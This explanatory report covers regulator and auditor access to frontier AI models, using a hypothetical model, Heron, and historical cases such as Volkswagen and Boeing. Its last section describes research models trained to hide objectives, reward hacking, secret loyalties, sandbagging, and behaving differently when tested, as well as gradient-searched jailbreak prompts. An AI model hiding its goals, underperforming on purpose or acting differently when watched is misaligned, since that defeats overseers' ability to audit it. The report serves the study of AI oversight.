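# Regulator access to model weights, training data and internal documentation

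## What does a reviewer of a safety case need to see?

Regulator access to AI models means that a public authority can examine a model and the records of how a company built it, without relying only on what the company publishes. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, concluded that the public and policymakers have only limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, particularly those used only inside the companies.

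A developer that wants to release such a model may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a government testing institute or an independent auditor, then has to check the argument. What this reviewer can conclude depends heavily on what the developer lets them see.

A hypothetical company has trained a model named Heron and plans to sell access to it over the internet. The company claims that Heron gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon.

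### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Until then, safety in industries like nuclear power had mostly meant following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because the rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case instead treats the system as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

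A safety case starts with a top claim, which Buhl and colleagues call the objective. This claim has to be about an outcome. "We followed best practice" is not enough, because a developer can follow best practice and still release something dangerous. In their own sketch of a case, the developer aims to show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. Heron's top claim is looser, and a reviewer would want it tightened before looking at any evidence. The reviewer would need to know whether a "novice" is someone with no laboratory training or a biology graduate who has never handled a pathogen. They would also need to know whether "meaningful help" means help beyond what a search engine offers, and how far beyond. The company needs to define these terms before the tests, because otherwise it could choose definitions that fit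 any result.

Below the top claim come sub-claims which, taken together, are supposed to establish it. Heron's developer offers four:

- Heron lacks the ability to help.
- Its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, hold against people who try to get round them.
- The company removed dangerous material from the training data.
- The company ran its tests honestly.

Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results or a report from outside experts who attacked the system. The case also needs to list its assumptions and state its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument is valid. Heron's case assumes that customers reach the model only through the company's servers, with the filters switched on. If someone steals the model, the case no longer applies. A case can also expire. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for some further training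 and for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software. After that year, the developer must write a new case.

Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because a sound one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The difficulty is greater for frontier AI. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. They say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system, and they list how to word the top claim among the unsolved problems. A reviewer of Heron's case should therefore expect gaps, and needs enough material to find them.

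### How companies make a frontier model

That material accumulates as the company builds the model. Developers first collect a very large amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of what they consider harmful. The company says it removed the dangerous biology from Heron's data at this stage. The stage leaves behind the data, the code that filtered it and, if staff kept one, a record of what the filter rejected.

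The next stage is pre-training. The company feeds the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. An algorithm adjusts those strengths, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During pre-training, the company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

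The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. In later training, called post-training, staff show it examples of good answers and reward the outputs they want. Heron also learns to refuse certain requests at this stage. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, can also weaken those refusals. Developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with every request, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

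Engineers then build the model into a product. They may add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, instructions that the customer never sees, and tools such as web search. This matters to a reviewer because Heron the model and Heron the product can behave quite differently. Before release, the company tests both and writes up its risk assessment, and somebody in authority decides whether to go ahead. The company may offer access through its own servers, as with Heron, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It then monitors and updates the product, so the version customers use in June may differ from the one a reviewer tested in March.

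A complete technical record of this process exists for one family of models well below the frontier. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code, intermediate checkpoints, final weights, training logs and testing software for models that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners built. The pre-training data alone come to about six trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The paper's estimate of the cost of training the larger model is $2.75 million, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour. An outsider can use this record to try to trace part of the model's reasoning back to the text it learned from. Nobody outside Heron's developer could attempt that with only the finished product.

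Even so, a release like that doesn't show how a company argued over its own decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor might ask for beyond the technical files, including board minutes, approval emails, reports of internal incidents, signed statements from management and interviews with staff. It also lists records of computing use, which an auditor can compare with the training runs the company has declared.

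### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for the depth of a review come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added a new one.

With **black-box access**, a reviewer sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. A reviewer of Heron would type questions and read answers, much as a customer does, though perhaps before release and without some of the filters. **Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability Heron assigned to each possible next word or the reasoning text it produced before answering. **White-box access** gives the reviewer full access to the weights and internal computation, and lets them retrain the model. **Outside-the-box access** covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, methods, internal test results and risk assessments.

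A reviewer can have the last of these without the other three. Someone who has read every document about Heron but never queried it knows what the company believed about the model. If reviewers get the weights but no documents, they can study the model itself, but they may never learn that the company ran a worrying test and left it out of the safety case.

Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the data, as does the glossary of Brundage and colleagues. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the data. A contract that promises "white-box access" to Heron could therefore leave it unclear whether the reviewer will see the training data. The wording of Casper and colleagues is safer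 because the parties must settle access to the model and access to the records separately.

### Checking the four claims

Heron's four sub-claims call for different artifacts, and no single kind of access reaches them all.

| Sub-claim | What would support it | What would refute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron lacks the ability | Poor results from a helpful-only version after a serious effort to get the best out of it | A version of Heron, perhaps after fine-tuning, that guides a novice through a critical step | Black-box access to the helpful-only version; white-box access to retrain it |
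| The safeguards hold | Records of long, skilled attacks on the finished product, all of them unsuccessful | One repeatable way of getting the forbidden help | Black-box access to the product; outside-the-box access to the filter designs |
| The company removed dangerous data | The final training data, with the filter code and a record of what it rejected | Dangerous papers still present in the final data | Outside-the-box access |
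| The company tested honestly | Complete logs of every test run, matched to the checkpoint on sale | A worse result that the company left out, or tests on a weaker checkpoint | Outside-the-box access |

If Heron lacks the ability by a wide margin, the top claim stands even if the safeguards are poor. But a lack of ability is hard to prove, because a low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused, or that the testers prompted it badly. In its template for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm in cyberspace, the AI Security Institute therefore says that the developer must explain why the tests were good enough, as well as giving the scores. The explanation could include evidence that the model was not underperforming on purpose and that the testers drew out what it could do. The Institute adds that confidence in such an argument should fall as the scores approach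 the level at which a system would count as dangerous.

If the reviewer can't be sure what the model is able to do, Heron's case depends mainly on its safeguards. One successful attack that others can repeat is enough to refute the claim that these safeguards work. Failed attacks, even a thousand of them, show only that those particular attackers failed, so the reviewer has to judge how skilled and persistent they were, which is hard to do from a summary.

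The company's claim about its training data is limited evidence of what Heron can do. Finding the dangerous papers in the data would show that the claim was false, but not that Heron can use them. If the papers are absent, Heron might still piece the knowledge together from harmless sources, or look it up if it has web search. Filtering is a reason to expect low test scores, but the tests must still confirm them.

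The rest of the safety case depends on the claim that testing was honest, because the evidence about ability and safeguards comes largely from the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Better access to the model helps a little, because a reviewer can repeat some of the tests, but it does not reveal a run that nobody mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. The reviewer has to confirm that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process, which is always harder than checking what the company did disclose.

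### Who is asking

How much of the table a reviewer can fill in also depends on their standing. A regulator is a public body with legal power over developers. Where the law allows, it can demand Heron's test logs and penalise a refusal, and it may also decide whether the release goes ahead. These powers vary between countries, and they don't guarantee that a regulator can see inside a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an external regulator as its standard example of a black-box investigator, who arrives after an incident and needs the developer's cooperation to investigate further.

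A government institute that tests by agreement has no such powers. Even if it has excellent staff and a good relationship with the company, the company can refuse access or offer very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate. The paper treats time as a separate dimension of access, which seems right. A week with Heron's weights might be less useful than a month of ordinary queries if the reviewer spends most of the week getting the software to run.

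Private auditors work under contract and see only what the contract lists. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as custom-made and mostly hidden from the public, and say developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the auditor may publish. They still favour private auditors over direct government audits, partly because private firms can pay for scarce expertise and expand faster. An auditor of Heron might well understand the model better than any regulator does, but could not require the developer to hand over the missing logs.

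### What deeper access costs

Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the more a reviewer can see, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Heron will not want that knowledge to reach a competitor. Deeper access also weakens security, because every extra copy of the model has to be guarded. A helpful-only Heron is the best version for testing the ability claim, but if the claim is wrong, it is also the version an attacker would most want to steal.

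Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these dangers as other industries do, with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, although these take up staff time. Candour is harder to protect this way. The most useful document in Heron's file might be an email in which an engineer doubts a test result, but an engineer who expects a regulator to read such an email may not write it.

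## What happened when regulators could not see the software in cars and aircraft?

Regulators have long had to judge cars and aircraft that run on software. In four well-documented cases they missed, or may have missed, something serious. Volkswagen used engine software to cheat on emissions tests. Drivers complained that their Toyotas accelerated without warning, and engineers still disagree about whether the software was to blame. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic system pushed their noses down. The robotaxi company Cruise left the worst part of an accident out of a report to the federal government. The regulators' rights to information, and how they used those rights, differed a good deal from case to case.

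### Volkswagen and the emissions test

A carmaker cannot sell a model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets the pollution limits. The application must list every auxiliary emission control device, which is any part or function that changes how the emission controls work in response to something like temperature or speed. The maker must also justify each device and name the measurements that trigger it, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group (ICCT, 2016). A device that weakens the controls in ordinary driving counts as a defeat device unless one of a few exceptions applies. The EPA does not certify cars that have one, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The EPA therefore had a right to a description of the software that Volkswagen used to cheat, but it relied on Volkswagen to write that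 description.

Apart from the application, the agency saw laboratory test results. In the main American test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the car follows a fixed speed profile for about 31 minutes. The profile is public so that anyone can repeat the test, but this also means manufacturers know exactly what their cars will face. *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes an earlier case of a company exploiting this. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a dirtier mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The official test at the time was run with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine.

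The International Council on Clean Transportation funded the tests that exposed Volkswagen's fraud because it wanted to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University laboratory that ran them. The project's award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). In spring 2013 the laboratory's engineers fitted portable emissions equipment to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California, through cities, along a highway and up and down hills.

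Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that on the road one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The first two cars emitted less than the limit in the official test, which was run on rollers at a California laboratory. Cold engines usually pollute more, but the road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts could not explain the gap. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and drew no conclusions beyond the three cars. WVU Today (2015), West Virginia University's news service, later confirmed that the first two cars were Volkswagens.

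These numbers showed that something was wrong, but not what it was. According to CAFEE's timeline, the report was submitted in May 2014, Volkswagen voluntarily recalled cars that December, and on 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted the defeat device to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company confessed after the two agencies demanded an explanation and made it clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without one.

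Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over roughly 590,000 cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. One of the crimes was obstruction of justice, because staff had destroyed documents. The EPA's internal auditors examined why the agency had missed the cheating for years. Outside experts told them there had been no clear red flags, according to Fox Business' *Audit*.

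Contag and colleagues worked out how the software recognised a test. They obtained copies of it from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts, who also traded technical documents bearing the copyright of Bosch, the supplier of the engine computer. One block of code had the harmless label "acoustic condition". By default, it treated the car as being under test. It compared the distance the car had travelled at each moment with stored curves, several of which closely followed official test cycles. Once the car had strayed outside all the curves, the software switched to the settings for normal driving, which polluted more. Some versions from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating, also checked whether anyone had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, which a driver has no reason to do during a test on rollers.

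The researchers then wrote a program to search for this block of code. It analysed 924 versions of the engine software, at an average of less than two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them.

### Toyota and unintended acceleration

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale. Under American law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can demand information when it investigates a suspected defect. It therefore had no routine reason to see Toyota's throttle-control software until complaints about sudden acceleration accumulated. In spring 2010, at Congress's request, it began a ten-month study. According to Quality Digest's *Results from NHTSA-NASA Study of Toyota Acceleration Problem* (2011), which reprints the official announcement, the agency enlisted NASA engineers because they knew about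 computer-controlled electronics, electromagnetic interference and software.

The NASA team got what most reviewers only ask for. It examined Toyota's circuits and more than 280,000 lines of source code, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. crimsonreason (2011), in *NHTSA-NASA Study of Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles*, a blog summary of the study, lists three methods:

- Automated tools searched the code for common mistakes.
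- Model checking explored the states the program could get into.
- Simulations tested the algorithms.

The team warned that no single technique of this kind catches every weakness.

NASA found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. NHTSA's investigation found only two mechanical causes, sticking pedals and trapped pedals, both already known. But NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) also states that the electronic system was too complex to prove that it could not cause the problem, and that failing to find a malfunction did not rule one out.

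Whether NASA missed anything is still in dispute. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma court heard a claim over the crash of a 2005 Camry that killed Barbara Schwarz and injured Jean Bookout. Yoshida (2013), in *Toyota Case*, reported that, of several hundred such cases, this was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony about the source code. Much of it came from Michael Barr, a software engineer hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Barr (2013), in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, says he led a team of seven engineers who had been reviewing the code since January 2012.

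Barr testified that several kinds of defect could corrupt the car's memory and stop a critical part of the program, which he called Task X, so that the driver lost control of the throttle. Tests on a vehicle confirmed that stopping Task X had this effect. They also showed that if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task stopped, the car kept accelerating until the driver took that foot completely off the pedal, which few people would do in a runaway car.

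In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million for each of the two victims and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. According to a copy of Barr's account that Benjaminson (2014) posted, the company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

The two reviews conflict less than the headlines suggested. NASA said it had found no proof of an electronic cause, and Barr said he had found defects capable of being one. Both statements can be true. The reviews do seem to disagree on some facts, including whether the car had hardware that detects and corrects memory errors. Such hardware would make Barr's explanation less likely. Ladkin (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a computer scientist's reading of the testimony, notes that the 2005 Camry apparently had none. The plaintiffs' side said Toyota had claimed otherwise. If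 so, NASA's engineers had the code but may have misunderstood the hardware it ran on.

Barr had more time than NASA, but he also had a client who needed him to find a fault. Some engineers reject his account of the crash. The verdict doesn't settle whether he was right, and outsiders can't easily settle it either. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult to see how the two agencies reached their conclusions. Barr's report runs to about 800 pages, and he says the public is unlikely to find it outside the court system.

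### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Of the four regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the strongest rights. It must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it can examine any part of that design. In practice, it delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's own employees, so Boeing pays the people who check its designs on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the version Boeing first assessed for safety, MCAS worked only at high speed and could tilt the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds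 and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

After the crashes, the FAA chartered a panel of aviation authorities from several countries to review the approval. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS, and that the documents did not evaluate MCAS as one complete system. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the panel's finding that the FAA had too few specialists on the new design and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. According to AINonline (2019), the panel also found that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA. The panel thought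 FAA engineers would probably have asked for a closer review if they had known the details.

Congressional investigators found further evidence that Boeing had withheld information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a worry that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Staff proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. The committee's Democratic majority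 staff wrote the report, so its judgements about blame are partisan to some degree, but these findings rest on Boeing's own records.

Most FAA staff learned how MCAS really behaved because of two crashes that killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019. The FAA's later review (2021) listed safety problems including that MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and that MCAS could repeatedly reset and push the nose down.

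### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run driverless cars on the state's roads and can suspend their permits. NHTSA requires companies to report serious crashes of automated vehicles. Cruise had to file one report within a day of a crash and further reports after 10 and 30 days. Both regulators could ask for video and data, but they relied on the company for the first account of what had happened.

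On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the accident as a side impact. The robotaxi then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise's staff met several regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its response, found that the staff had played or tried to play a 45-second video of the whole event. In its summary of that review, Cruise conceded that nobody pointed out the dragging aloud. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the dragging in the video. Vice reported that a Cruise executive's email summary to the DMV left out the dragging. The company's first written report to NHTSA also omitted it.

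The DMV later said that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise eventually admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a charge while the company meets certain terms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA separately imposed a penalty of $1.5 million.

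Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and found that the evidence did not establish any intent to deceive regulators in the meetings of 3 October. That finding covers the spoken briefings, so it doesn't contradict the company's later admission about a written report. Cruise had hired the firm, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Cruise's owner, General Motors, was also a client. He notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those inside General Motors.

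### Would reading the code have helped?

Regulators in these cases did not see what the software did because they had no access to it, they had access but not enough expertise, they delegated the review, or the company deceived them. Most of the cases involve more than one of these reasons.

| Case | Main cause | What made it worse | What could have exposed the problem sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Deceit | The EPA did not routinely read the code and ran a predictable test | Tests on the road, then a look at the code |
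| Toyota | No access until complaints accumulated | NHTSA had to borrow expertise, and the review was short | Uncertain, because experts disagree about whether software was to blame |
| Boeing | Delegated review | Too few FAA specialists, and information that Boeing held back | An updated safety assessment and the simulator results |
| Cruise | Deceit | Regulators relied on the company's summary | The full video and the car's own records |

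Demanding Cruise's source code would have helped regulators very little. A reviewer might have found the flaw that made the car pull over, but the regulators were missing a basic fact about an accident that had already happened, which Cruise's video showed.

Access to the code would not have helped the FAA much with the 737 MAX either. MCAS largely did what Boeing had designed it to do. The design itself was dangerous because it relied on one sensor and on the assumption that pilots would react quickly. An engineer could have checked every line of code against the specification and found no error. The FAA needed to know that the specification had changed since the safety assessment, and what had happened in the simulator. It had the legal power to request both, but its certification engineers did not know there was anything to request.

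Regulators did get Toyota's code, but reading it did not settle the matter. The case suggests that a code review is limited by the reviewers' time, skill and background information. Some governments have tried to build this expertise permanently, in centres that inspect foreign firms' telecoms code.

Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's cheating in its software, so the case is the strongest argument for giving regulators access to code. But they began after Volkswagen had confessed, knew roughly what they were looking for, and had technical documents that explained the code. An EPA engineer reading the same files in 2009 would have seen something called an acoustic condition and had no reason to suspect it. Contag and colleagues' program also detects only software that compares a journey with stored curves. In the same study they found a cruder, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, but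 the program could not yet find devices of that kind automatically.

The West Virginia engineers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars under conditions that its software was not written to anticipate, and they needed neither the code nor the company's cooperation. The EPA reached the same conclusion about testing. A week after it accused Volkswagen, it wrote to manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for defeat devices, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) records. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* has since described a method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls by testing the vehicle alone.

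Even so, sixteen months passed between the West Virginia report and the confession. During that time Volkswagen offered a recall, and new versions of the software included the steering-wheel check. If regulators had been able to compare each new version with the last, they might have found the explanation much sooner. Access to the code would have been most useful after the road test had shown them where to look.

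A reviewer of Heron is in a similar position. If the company knows the test questions in advance, good answers prove little, and some models behave differently when tested, even if nobody at the company intended it. The reviewer should therefore write some new questions and send them through an ordinary customer account. They should also ask what has changed in Heron since the company wrote its safety case, and request the original logs of any incident as well as a summary.

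If the answers look wrong, someone has to make the company explain them. The EPA and CARB could do this because they could refuse to certify Volkswagen's next diesel cars, but an institute that tests AI models by agreement has no certificate to withhold.

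## What can a reviewer learn from queries, and what only from the model's internals?

Most outside reviewers of frontier models test them by sending questions. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) notes that these reviewers generally get only black-box access before a release. Good answers are weak evidence for a safety claim.

### What clean answers prove

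Suppose that Heron gives forbidden help in a fraction p of all conversations, and nobody knows p. The chance that one randomly chosen conversation is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who has seen n clean conversations and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives solves this equation:

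(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean conversations, the upper bound on Heron's failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers hold a million conversations with Heron every day, the test cannot rule out 300 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean conversations, all graded correctly.

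Even this bound depends on two assumptions. The test conversations must be independent, and ten thousand rewordings of the same question count as far fewer than ten thousand independent trials. The conversations must also be a random sample of those Heron will have in use. Someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't choose prompts at random but keeps trying until one works, and that prompt may be so odd that a random sample would almost never include it. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

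### What gradients, activations and retraining add

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024) argues that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than queries do. A reviewer with only queries has to guess which inputs matter. Asking the model why it gave an answer helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match the computation behind the answer.

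With the weights, a reviewer can compute gradients, which show how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. To search for a prompt that makes Heron give a forbidden answer, the reviewer can use the gradients to choose a change that should make that answer more likely, then recalculate and repeat. Without gradients, the reviewer has to guess at changes and check the output after each one.

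This works best on images because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Some attacks on language models instead use gradients to pick promising word substitutions and then try them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues add that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradients computed on an openly available model. Attackers can use the same method against Heron, but a reviewer who has its weights could compute gradients on Heron itself and search for such prompts more precisely than most attackers can.

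Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether these numbers encode a particular fact. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users by adapting to their politics. A reviewer can query the model and compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but only on the questions the reviewer thinks to ask. A reviewer who can see the activations can also train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If no probe succeeds, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics, which is evidence that the model doesn't adapt to them even in untested conversations, though the probes may have been too weak to detect it.

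A reviewer can also alter the model's activations directly and see whether it still behaves safely. Some failures are easier to provoke this way than through text. Retraining the model can bring back harmful abilities that the developer's safety training only suppressed.

Outside-the-box access makes all of this more efficient. The developer's test results show a reviewer where to look, and its code saves the reviewer weeks of rebuilding software. A reviewer who knows how Heron's filters work can test them separately from the model.

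Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not directly compare reviewers who had different levels of access. Much of their best evidence comes from image models, and they acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Other researchers have since run something closer to a direct comparison.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden fault and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the auditors and compare their tools. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a blind version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to hide this. Teams with different levels of access then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart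 and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that just questioning the model never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, while tools that break activations into recognisable features could.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. An agent that could chat with the model, inspect its internals and search its training data won 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They found that the tools for inspecting internals and searching the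 data were the key to winning. They had developed the agents on this same game, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested a much wider range of faults and got the opposite result. They made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the results for ordinary chat alone and with some of the added tools.

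| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

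The three successful tools came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but they made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent found it through ordinary chat in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can name, the agent found it in 8, because it could follow up features connected with AI governance. It found the behaviour in 15 runs by writing the first words of the model's answers with the helper. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped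 the agent find this, but when it had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

Cywiński and colleagues found much the same with models that knew a secret and denied knowing it. Writing the start of the model's answer, or having the model write the user's side of the conversation, revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of their three settings. White-box tools helped, but less. In the third setting, hardly any technique worked when the auditor asked for the secret directly.

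These tools count as black-box, but many chat products don't let a customer write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format. A developer could therefore give Heron's reviewer "black-box access" and still withhold the most effective black-box methods, so the agreement has to list those methods.

All these methods have trouble detecting behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Lamerton and Roger tested models with a narrow secret loyalty. Question-based audits never detected it until the auditors knew whom the model favoured, although a review of the training data did find the cause. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues found that auditors could not reliably identify models that underperformed on purpose, even when they could examine the models' internals.

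### When the model recognises the test

A reviewer who relies on queries assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, undermines that assumption. It also undermines the rule of three, because test conversations that Heron recognises are not a sample of its ordinary ones. A million clean answers might show only that Heron behaves well when it detects a reviewer.

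According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model had harmful aims. The model's outputs so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The problem is harder to deal with when a model recognizes a test but its outputs don't mention it, because the reviewer gets no warning.

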